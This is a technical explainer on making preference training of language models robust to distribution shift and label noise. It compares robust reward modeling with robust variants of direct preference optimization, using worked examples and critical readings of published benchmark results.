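# Distributionally robust reward modeling versus robustness built directly into preference optimization

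## Two routes from human comparisons to a trained policy

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to people's judgments of its answers. This follows pretraining on a large body of text and usually also supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. The data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert answers.

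Developers can use human comparisons to train a language model in two ways. In the two-stage route, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model toward high scores. In the direct route, they train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

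Both routes assume that the comparisons in the training set resemble the judgments of the people who will later use the model, but often they don't. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences differ by region, demography and language and shift with social trends. Annotators also make mistakes. One response is distributionally robust training, which minimizes the largest average loss over a set of plausible data distributions instead of the average loss on the training data. Developers can use it in either route, but it may not give the same protection in both, because the two routes use the comparisons at different steps.

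### From labels to scores

Most methods link labels to scores with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has an unobserved reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. One justification, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, take from the older literature on consumer and transport choices, is that the annotator perceives each reward with some random noise and picks whichever looks larger. If the noise terms are independent and follow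 a standard Gumbel distribution, the formula above comes out exactly.

The model can only represent preferences that rank the responses in a consistent order, and a group may have no such order even when each of its members does. Zeng and colleagues give the classic example of three people with three different rankings, where two thirds prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. No reward function fits that pattern. Both routes have this limitation in their standard forms.

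To fit a reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a single comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training minimizes its average over the data set. Only the difference between two scores enters. Adding the same constant to every response to a given prompt changes nothing, so the data can never settle the absolute level of the scores.

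### From scores to a policy

A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response, given the prompt; a language model is a policy in this sense. The second stage looks for the policy with the highest value of

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π itself. Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The KL strength β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Without enough of it the result can be overoptimization, in which further training raises the learned reward while true quality falls.

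This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The normalizer Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. For any fixed prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at π = π_r, so π_r is the best policy. A larger β keeps this policy closer to π_ref and gives the scores less influence.

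Reinforcement learning is still needed even when the formula is known, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. Developers instead approach the optimum by sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the policy to favor the better ones.

### Reading the formula backwards

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sampling. They took the optimal policy as given and solved for the reward:

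r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the comparisons that mentions no reward model at all:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by the policy's implicit reward, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for comparisons that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order.

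The substitution places little restriction on which rewards can be represented. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be written as an implicit reward, up to a constant per prompt. But the derivation starts from a policy that is optimal for some reward, and DPO minimizes its loss over policies without enforcing that condition. Zeng and colleagues point out that the minimizers of the DPO loss therefore include every solution of the two-stage problem and some others. In their toy case, the data show only that one response is preferred to a second, and the reference policy assigns zero probability to a third. The two-stage solution also assigns the third response zero probability, but some minimizers of the DPO loss assign it positive probability.

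### An example with three responses

A small example that can be solved by hand shows where the two routes agree and where they have no data to guide them. It has one prompt with three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and β = 1. Annotators compared A with B many times, and 80% preferred A, but nobody compared C with either.

Write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average reward-model loss is −0.8 log σ(g) − 0.2 log σ(−g), which is smallest where σ(g) = 0.8, that is, at

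g = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

Since the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the optimal policy favors A over B by a factor of exp(1.39), or 4 to 1. DPO reaches the same odds in one step. With this reference policy and β = 1, the gap in implicit reward is log(π(A)/π(B)). DPO's loss is the same function of this gap as the reward model's loss is of its reward gap, so its minimum also gives odds of 4 to 1. The policy's odds match the annotators' split only because β = 1. Both routes would give 16 to 1 with β = 0.5 and 2 to 1 with β = 2.

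In the two-stage route, the reward model has to extrapolate to score C. If B and C both score 0 and A scores 1.39, the policy puts 67% on A and about 17% on each of the others. If the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 3 instead, the policy puts 80% on C and 16% on A. In the direct route, C does not appear in the loss. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0% has exactly the same DPO loss as one that gives them 8%, 2% and 90%, because both make A four times as likely as B.

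### The worst case over a set of distributions

Ordinary training treats the collected data as a faithful sample of what is to come. Distributionally robust optimization replaces that single distribution with a set U of candidates, the ambiguity set, and solves

min over θ, max over Q in U, of the average loss of θ when the data come from Q,

where θ stands for the parameters of the reward model or the policy. The inner maximum is the robust loss. When the objective is a reward to maximize, the counterpart is the robust value, the smallest expected reward that a policy earns over the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on newsvendors who know only the mean and variance of demand. They place it between two older approaches: stochastic programming, which trusts one distribution completely, and robust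 optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome and can be far too cautious.

An ambiguity set for preference data usually contains every distribution within some radius ρ of the training distribution. At ρ = 0 only the training distribution remains and the method reduces to ordinary training. A larger ρ covers bigger shifts and makes the result more conservative. Four measures of distance are common:

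- **Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.
- **KL divergence** is the average, under the shifted distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability.
- **Chi-squared divergence** is the average, under the training distribution, of the squared difference between that ratio and 1.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the lowest cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability mass, given a price for carrying one data point to another.

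The choice of ambiguity set matters at least as much as its radius. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts sets that reweight examples with sets that transport them. Kuhn and colleagues show that a KL or chi-squared set contains no distribution that gives weight to anything the training distribution rules out, so around a finite data set it contains only reweightings of the existing comparisons. Total variation would in principle allow new data points, but most of the literature uses a restricted version that excludes them. Under that version, a radius of 0.1 lets a tenth of the total weight move from some comparisons to others. A Wasserstein set can include distributions that give weight to uncollected comparisons near the collected ones. The cost function determines what counts as near, and Dong warns that it may not reflect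 human judgments of similarity.

### What the worst case can range over

For each comparison, the model produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks one. The policy then receives scores for its own responses. A robust method can guard against the worst case in the mix of prompts and comparisons, in the labels, or in the scores. This choice explains most of the differences between robust methods in the two routes.

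*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses the problem of prompts unlike those in a model's training data. It gives robust versions of reward-model training, the reinforcement learning stage and DPO, each of which optimizes for the worst mix of prompts. In reward-model training, this is the mix on which the reward model predicts labels most poorly. In the reinforcement learning stage, it is the mix on which the policy earns the least reward after the KL penalty, with the learned reward model's scores left unchanged.

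Labels can be wrong even when the mix is right, because annotators make mistakes or future users disagree with them. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses a separate ambiguity set for this possibility, which lets the probability that one response beats the other shift by a limited amount for each prompt and pair of responses. In the example, the true share preferring A might be 70% instead of 80%.

The distinction between the mix of comparisons and their labels is not sharp. In the method of Mandal and colleagues, each data point includes which response won, so reweighting comparisons can also shift weight toward the 20% who preferred B. The same is true of the robust DPO methods of Xu and colleagues, whose ambiguity sets cover prompts, responses and labels jointly. Jian and Yang class those methods as protecting against overall shift, with no component for any particular source of it. A joint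 set covers more sources of shift, but they all share a single radius, with no part reserved for the shift a developer is worried about.

A worst case over scores treats the reward model's scores as uncertain and leaves the preference data unchanged. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) start from a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible scores, for instance from an ensemble of reward models. An imagined adversary may shift that distribution toward low scores, limited by a KL penalty instead of a fixed radius. The policy then trains on the resulting worst-case score.

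Any of these precautions could matter for A and B. Reweighting the comparisons or flipping labels can change the gap between them, but it provides no evidence about C, which nobody compared. A Wasserstein set might extend to C if its cost function happened to place C close to A or B. Jian and Yang, who protect groups of annotators, prompts and labels all at once, deliberately leave the distribution of response pairs unchanged, reasoning that an offline data set fixes it. A worst case over scores can affect C directly by lowering the score the reward model has extrapolated for it.

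## Training a reward model against the worst-case mix of comparisons

In the two-stage approach, developers can account for a worst-case mix of comparisons as early as reward model training. The method of Mandal and colleagues needs only a small change to ordinary training.

### One training step

Each step of their algorithm has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of n comparisons at random.
2. Compute the usual loss on each one with the current reward model.
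3. Find the weights q₁, …, qₙ that make the weighted sum of the losses as large as possible. The weights must be non-negative, add up to one, and lie within total-variation distance ρ of equal weights, meaning that ½ Σ |qᵢ − 1/n| ≤ ρ.
4. Hold those weights fixed and change the reward model's parameters in the direction that lowers the weighted loss.

The next batch gets new weights, because the losses have changed. Ordinary training is the same procedure without part 3.

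Mandal and colleagues find the worst-case weights with a general-purpose optimizer, but for total variation, sorting the losses is enough. The worst-case weights result from removing a total weight of ρ from the comparisons with the lowest losses, starting with the lowest and reducing each to zero before moving to the next, and adding all of it to the comparison with the highest loss.

If a batch of four comparisons has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, equal weights of 0.25 give an average loss of 0.5. With a radius of 0.25, the worst-case mix moves all the weight from the comparison with loss 0.1 to the one with loss 1.2. The weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the loss rises to 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.6 = 0.775.

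Hard comparisons affect the training step more than their weights alone indicate, even in ordinary training, because the magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to a comparison's score gap is proportional to 1 − e^(−loss). In this batch, the hardest comparison accounts for 51% of the total gradient magnitude under equal weights and 71% under the worst-case weights.

All the added weight goes to the hardest comparison in the batch, however large the batch is. In the reward-model experiments of Mandal and colleagues, each processor handled 16 comparisons at a time. At that size, a radius of 0.2 raises the hardest comparison's weight from 6% to 26% and removes the three easiest. A radius of 0.4 raises it to 46% and removes the six easiest.

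### How reweighting shifts the labels

In the running example, 80% of annotators preferred A to B, and ordinary training sets the reward gap g = r(A) − r(B) to 1.39. Whenever A has the higher score, the comparisons that B won have the larger losses, so the worst case moves weight to them from those that A won. At a radius of 0.1 the effective split is 70 to 30, and the best gap becomes

g = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

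Because the example has only one prompt, the whole shift falls on the labels.

At a radius of 0.3, the effective split is 50 to 50 and the gap is zero, so robust training has erased the preference. A larger radius leaves the gap at zero and cannot reverse the preference. When A and B have equal scores, every comparison has the same loss, log 2 ≈ 0.69, and no reweighting can raise it.

A smaller reward gap affects the later policy much as a larger KL strength β does, because the optimal policy depends on the rewards only through r/β. With β = 1, a gap of 0.85 gives odds of 2.3 to 1 in favor of A, while the ordinary reward model gives 4 to 1. Ordinary training with β raised to 1.64 would produce the same odds as the smaller gap. So if a robust reward model leads to a better policy, raising β may achieve some of the improvement more easily.

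The equivalence breaks down once the data contain more than one pair of responses, because robust training flattens the strongest preferences first, while a larger β shrinks every gap by the same factor. Suppose that annotators agree 95% of the time on one pair and split 60 to 40 on another, and that each pair supplies half the comparisons. The ordinary gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. At a radius of 0.1, the worst case acts only on the clear-cut pair, because its rare dissenting labels have the highest losses and its majority labels have the lowest. The effective split for that pair falls to 75 to 25 and its gap to 1.10, while the gap for the divisive pair stays at 0.41.

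### What the convergence theorem covers

Mandal and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear rewards, where each score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, with about 1/ε² comparisons in each batch, to bring the expected robust loss within roughly ε of its minimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. For neural networks, which they use in their experiments, they expect a weaker result, convergence to a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss.

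The batch size matters because a small batch tends to miss the hardest comparisons in the data, so its robust loss is too low on average. The proof relies on a bound for this shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but that bound does not hold in general for total variation. If one of 400,000 comparisons has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0, the true robust loss at a radius of 0.2 is 0.2, because the worst case can move a fifth of all the weight onto that one comparison. A batch of 10,000 misses it about 97.5% of the time, so the average shortfall is about 0.195, which exceeds the bound of 0.153.

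Mandal and colleagues adapted the argument from a result for chi-squared sets, which limit the weight on any single data point, but total variation sets have no such limit. In practice, the algorithm protects against whatever hard comparisons appear in its batches, and rare kinds of comparison get less protection than the radius implies.

Even a sound version of the theorem would concern only the loss on comparisons and would not bound the value of a policy later trained against the reward model. In the running example, a reward model could reach the lowest possible robust loss and still give any score to C, which nobody compared.

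### Results on RewardBench

Mandal and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which pools several public preference data sets, and varied the radius from 0.1 to 1. They then ran the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. Its categories are Chat, Safety, Reasoning and Chat-Hard, which includes polished responses that fail to follow the instruction. Guessing scores 50% (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026).

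The category scores below are for Gemma, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the overall averages from single runs.

| Radius | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average (five Gemma runs) | Average (one Gemma run) | Average (one Mistral run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.6 |
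| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 73.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 82.3 | 33.6 | 58.2 | 50.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 | 66.8 |
| 0.8 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 56.5 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 73.3 | 63.2 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

Over five runs, the best radius raises Gemma's average by 0.6 points. The two averages have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The clearest change at radius 0.2 is a 2.5-point drop in Chat-Hard, more than three times the standard error of the difference. Reasoning gains 4.6 points and accounts for the whole improvement, since the average of the other three categories falls from 74.2 to 73.5. At every radius, Mistral's average is lower than with ordinary training.

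The gain in Reasoning is hard to interpret. RewardBench weights mathematics and code equally in this category. In the single Gemma run, radius 0.2 raises the mathematics score from 47.7, about chance level, to 61.7, while the average over six programming languages rises only from 82.8 to 83.9. But the mathematics score can also rise when a reward model has broken down. Mistral at radius 1 scores 64.7 on mathematics, up from 51.0 with ordinary training, while its code average falls from 92 to 55. That pattern would make sense if some surface feature separates the right solutions from the wrong ones. Mandal and colleagues say it is unclear why distributional robustness should help with reasoning.

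The single-run and five-run results for Gemma disagree at larger radii. In the single run, 0.4 is the best radius, with an average of 74.6, and radius 1 also beats ordinary training. Over five runs, radius 0.4 lowers the score by more than 11 points, and radius 1 leaves the model no better than chance. The largest improvement that Mandal and colleagues highlight, 23.4 points on mathematics, comes from the single run at radius 0.4. Over five runs at that radius, the Reasoning score fell to 52.1. The standard error of 4.0 at that radius implies that individual runs typically differed from their mean by about 9 points. Perhaps training succeeds in some runs and fails in others. Either way, the five-run figures deserve more trust than the single-run figures, which include all the Mistral results.

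The ordinary Gemma reward model in the running example agrees with 76.5% of held-out labels from Unified-Feedback. If annotators split in that proportion on every pair of responses, the robust gap would vanish at a radius of about 0.26, which may explain why the trouble starts between 0.2 and 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because real pairs vary in how clear-cut they are.

Mandal and colleagues also measured agreement with human labels on two data sets from outside the training collection, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. At radius 0.2, the robust model scores 82.4 on HHH Alignment and 72.9 on MT-Bench, compared with 83.3 and 72.7 for the ordinary model. All these tests check only which response has the higher score, so they don't measure how much robust training has shrunk the gaps between scores. The size of those gaps determines how strongly the later policy favors one response over another.

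Changing the training data helped Gemma at least as much as changing the loss. When Mandal and colleagues left HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic, out of Unified-Feedback, two runs of ordinary training averaged 73.6 and 73.0 on RewardBench. Robust training on all of Unified-Feedback reached 72.9 at its best radius.

### Methods for corrupted labels

HH-RLHF may be an unusually noisy source. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to check five public data sets for suspect labels. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another human-labeled set, but under 7% in each of the other three. Some of the flagged labels probably reflect honest disagreement, which such a tool cannot easily distinguish from error.

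Ordinary training tolerates a lot of random label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, randomizing half the training labels lowered a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. Random labels pull an 80 to 20 split toward 50 to 50 without changing which response is ahead. Systematic mistakes can put the other response ahead, and several methods aim to limit the damage. These methods do the opposite of worst-case reweighting, which gives extra weight to a high-loss comparison even if its label is wrong.

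An early example is R³M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives each comparison its own adjustable offset δ, which can explain away a label that the rewards do not fit. The loss on a comparison becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + δ) + λ|δ|,

where the penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most offsets at zero. For a given reward model, the best offset is log(1/λ − 1) minus the score gap, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 0.5, for instance, a comparison gets an offset exactly when the reward model ranks its two responses the wrong way round. Substituting the best offset back into the loss shows that no comparison can push on the score gap with a force greater than λ, whereas in ordinary training the force can approach 1. One badly wrong label therefore does limited harm.

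Bukharin and colleagues prove that their estimator recovers the true rewards as accurately as clean data would allow, if few enough labels are corrupted. But the theorem sets the penalty so high that every offset is zero, so the result applies equally to ordinary training. The experiments are more informative about the method. On three simulated robot-control tasks with artificially corrupted labels, R³M beat ordinary reward training in 26 of 27 settings, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The language experiments applied a DPO version of R³M to Llama-2 7B. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, its dialogue responses beat the reference model's 64.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for standard DPO.

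Pan and colleagues go further and discard suspect data. Their method, SelectiveRM, learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. It matches the rated responses to the reward model's own predictions, judging each match by how similar the texts are and how closely the ratings agree. It then keeps a set fraction of the data and drops the worst matches. On a safety data set with artificially flipped labels, this raised the share of variance that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained by reinforcement learning against the SelectiveRM reward model scored 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.727 for ordinary reward training.

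A filter like this can also discard good data. If a small group of users sincerely disagrees with the majority, its ratings will look inconsistent with those of similar responses. SelectiveRM would tend to drop these ratings, while worst-case reweighting would tend to give them more influence, and the loss alone cannot show which is right.

A few trusted labels can help to settle the matter. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of carefully checked ratings to estimate how likely each of the other ratings is to be flipped. They then correct the loss so that the expected errors cancel. If a favorable rating and an unfavorable one each have a 20% chance of being flipped, for example, the corrected loss for a favorable rating is

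(0.8 × loss if the rating is right − 0.2 × loss if it is wrong) / 0.6.

The corrected loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the loss on the true rating. The correction is exact only if the estimated flip rates are exact, and the trusted ratings must cover the kinds of responses where mistakes occur.

These methods all use responses that somebody has already judged, so none provides evidence about C. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate policy to search for unfamiliar responses that the reward model scores highly but a second reward model scores low, then adds those responses to the training data as examples of bad answers. This search could expose the error if the first model had mistakenly given C a score of 3, but not if both models overrated C.

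## Putting the worst case into direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so protection against a worst-case distribution has to go into the policy's own loss. Let m be the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response of a comparison. The DPO loss on that comparison is then −log σ(m), and robust DPO solves

min over π, max over Q in U, of the average of −log σ(m) when the comparisons come from Q.

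This objective has the same form as robust reward-model training, with the policy's gap in place of the reward model's. The inner maximum is difficult to compute because a developer has comparisons only from the training distribution, and the other distributions in U may give weight to comparisons that nobody has collected. The main versions of robust DPO differ in which part of the data they let vary and in how they compute or approximate the maximum.

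### Reweighting comparisons by their loss

Xu and colleagues developed two versions. The first, KLDPO, measures distance by KL divergence, so its ambiguity set contains only reweightings of the existing comparisons. The worst-case weights have a simple form:

weight of comparison i ∝ exp(ℓᵢ/τ),

where ℓᵢ is the comparison's current DPO loss and τ is a temperature. A lower temperature puts more weight on the hardest comparisons. Every radius corresponds to some τ, but the right τ changes whenever the losses change. Xu and colleagues avoid this calculation by holding τ fixed. Each training step computes the losses in a batch, turns them into weights and updates the policy on the weighted loss.

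For the batch from the previous section, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2, setting τ = 1 gives weights of about 0.15, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.46 and raises the average loss from 0.5 to 0.71. Every comparison keeps some weight, whereas a total-variation set with a radius of 0.25 removed the easiest one entirely. At τ = 0.1, the hardest comparison gets 99.9% of the weight.

With a fixed temperature, the effective radius shrinks as training reduces the losses. If all four losses fall to a tenth of their original size, the weights at τ = 1 range only from 24% to 27%. The corresponding KL radius falls from about 0.11 to about 0.001, so the objective is close to ordinary DPO.

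A suitable temperature also depends on β. For their larger models, Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 with τ = 0.005 or 0.01. Suppose the policy has raised the log-odds of the preferred response by 10 on one comparison, which takes a change of about 0.03 per token in a 300-token response, and left them unchanged on another. At β = 0.01 the two losses differ by only 0.05, but at τ = 0.005 the second comparison gets about 17,000 times the weight of the first. Training at such settings may concentrate on a few comparisons in each batch of 128.

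*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite choice in Dr. DPO, which reduces the influence of suspect labels by giving more weight to comparisons that the policy already ranks correctly.

### Replacing the maximum with a gradient penalty

The second version, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein set, which can include altered comparisons that are close to the collected ones. Finding the exact maximum would require searching over possible alterations, so Xu and colleagues use a general approximation for small Wasserstein sets. The robust loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus the set's radius times the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. A large gradient means that a small change in the data could raise the loss a lot.

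Because tokens are discrete, WDPO takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its input tokens. This requires a second gradient computation at every step, and Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model because of the extra computation.

The implementation departs from the theory in two further ways. The theory uses the root mean square of the gradients, which is noisy when each processor handles only a few comparisons, so Xu and colleagues drop the square root and add ρ times the squared gradient of each comparison to its loss. They justify this as an upper bound, since √x is less than x when x is above 1. The bound fails when x is below 1, so small gradients get a weaker penalty than they would under the theory.

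The penalty also doesn't account for label flips, because it covers only small movements in embedding space. An exact worst case over Xu and colleagues' joint set could flip some labels, though doing so would use up some of the change the set allows.

By the chain rule, the squared gradient for a comparison equals σ(−m)² times the squared sensitivity of the gap m. The first factor is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.002 at a gap of 3, and 0.00004 at a gap of 5. So WDPO discourages sensitivity mainly on comparisons that the policy has not yet fitted.

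### Letting the labels vary

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a joint ambiguity set makes training too cautious by guarding against implausible prompts and responses. Developers control how they collect both and can gather more, while annotators remain inconsistent however large the data set grows. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore varies only the probability that one response beats the other. If the data put that probability at q, the worst case may use any p that satisfies

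(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q).

This is a chi-squared set for a choice with two outcomes. The worst case moves q by √(ρ q(1 − q)) against whichever response the policy currently favors, stopping if q reaches 0 or 1. The formula is exact and adds almost no computation to training.

In the running example, where 80% of annotators prefer A to B, a radius of 0.0625 lowers q to 0.7 and the best gap from 1.39 to 0.85. Total-variation reweighting had the same effect at a radius of 0.1. The methods differ when some pairs are clearer than others. With one pair split 95 to 5 and another split 60 to 40, all the weight that total-variation reweighting moved at a radius of 0.1 came from the clear pair. DPO-PRO with a radius of 0.01 lowers the clear pair's gap from 2.94 to 2.56 and the divisive pair's from 0.41 to 0.20, so it weakens the uncertain preference proportionally far more.

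Most data sets, however, have a single label for each pair, so q is either 0 or 1. The permitted shift is then zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating q from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to a language-model judge, or a reward model's scores. If none of these is available, a developer can smooth the labels by replacing 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε.

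Jian and Yang combine three worst cases in TPO, each with its own radius: the shares of different groups of comparisons can shift, prompt embeddings can move slightly, and some labels can flip. At each training step, the algorithm first searches for small changes to the prompt embeddings that raise the loss. It then increases the weight of groups with high losses and updates the policy.

The label part has an exact formula. Flipping a label changes the loss from −log σ(m) to −log σ(−m), and the difference between the two is exactly m. If the worst case can flip a fraction ρ of the label probability, it does so whenever m is positive, and the loss becomes

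−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

For positive gaps, this equals label smoothing with ε = ρ. It works on data with one label per pair, because the permitted shift does not depend on how much annotators disagreed.

### Tests under preference shift

Xu and colleagues first simulated a change in what users want. They trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on texts labeled by emotion. They used a reward that was 90% fear and 10% anger to determine the preference labels, then scored the trained models on mixtures with more anger. DPO did best close to the training mixture, but its score fell sharply as the weight on anger increased, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level.

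A second experiment used labels from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities, to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each training run used an equal mixture of two qualities, and the test covered five measures, three of them absent from training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures in each of three runs. ArmoRM provided both the training labels and the test scores, so the experiment did not test whether people would agree with those scores.

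Xu and colleagues also tested their models on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which has six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Jian and Yang later tested the same Llama models on it. Both studies sampled several responses per prompt and used the ones ArmoRM scored highest and lowest as a preference pair. The table below shows average percentages over the six benchmarks, with the best result where a study tried several settings of a robust method.

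| Study | Base model | DPO | KLDPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 29.3 | 29.2 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 | 38.7 | 34.0 | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 42.0 | – | – |
| Jian and Yang | Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | – | 28.0 | 28.8 |
| Jian and Yang | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.5 | – | – | 38.2 |
| Jian and Yang | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | – | – | 43.0 |

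KLDPO makes large gains on the two larger models, but much of its advantage may come from avoiding damage that DPO training seems to have done to Xu and colleagues' baseline. On the 8B model, KLDPO raises instruction following from 62 to 75 and mathematics from 3 to 22, while multistep reasoning drops from 44 to 36. Ordinary DPO in Jian and Yang's study also scores 75 on instruction following, with 20 on mathematics, and its overall average almost equals KLDPO's. Jian and Yang's DPO runs used β = 0.1 instead of 0.01, a higher learning rate, one pass through the data instead of two, and different prompts. A larger β might have been enough to prevent the damage.

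The evidence for WDPO is mixed too. On the 1B model, Xu and colleagues found that it raised the instruction-following score from 48 to 52, while Jian and Yang found a drop from 51 to 48. The leaderboard measures general ability, so a good score is weak evidence that WDPO protects against a change in preferences.

Jian and Yang's main experiment tests such protection more directly. They built comparisons from the same emotion data set and changed the test set in four ways: a different mix of six groups, prompts with synonyms substituted, labels from a shifted reward, and all three at once. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test comparisons that the policy ranks correctly. The figures below are averages over the four shifted tests, first for all comparisons and then for the group with the lowest accuracy.

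| Base model | DPO, all | WDPO, all | TPO, all | DPO, worst group | WDPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.6 | 84.0 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.1 | – | 80.0 | 74.0 | – | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.6 | 86.8 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0 | – | 89.2 | 81.6 | – | 86.3 |

TPO performs best on all four models. Its advantage is largest on the 3B models, but DPO did worse on those than on the smaller model of the same family, which suggests that the training settings were poorly suited to the larger models. On Llama-3.2-1B, where DPO did best, TPO adds 1.1 points overall and 0.5 points for the worst group. Three runs of each method on that test set typically differed by about half a point in overall accuracy and by one or two points in the worst group. WDPO helps Qwen2.5-0.5B and slightly hurts Llama-3.2-1B.

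The parts of TPO do not always perform best on the shifts Jian and Yang designed them for. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the prompt part alone averages 84.2, compared with 83.4 for the label part and 82.7 for the group part. When only the labels shift, the prompt part scores 85.0 and the label part 83.3. This may be because the shifted reward changes preferences in a particular direction, while the label part only makes the policy less confident in every label.

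TPO's label part did better against deliberate corruption. Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. The label part beat all the baselines at the higher corruption rates when they flipped the labels of the comparisons with the largest reward gaps, but rDPO, a method designed for random flips, did best when they chose the comparisons at random.

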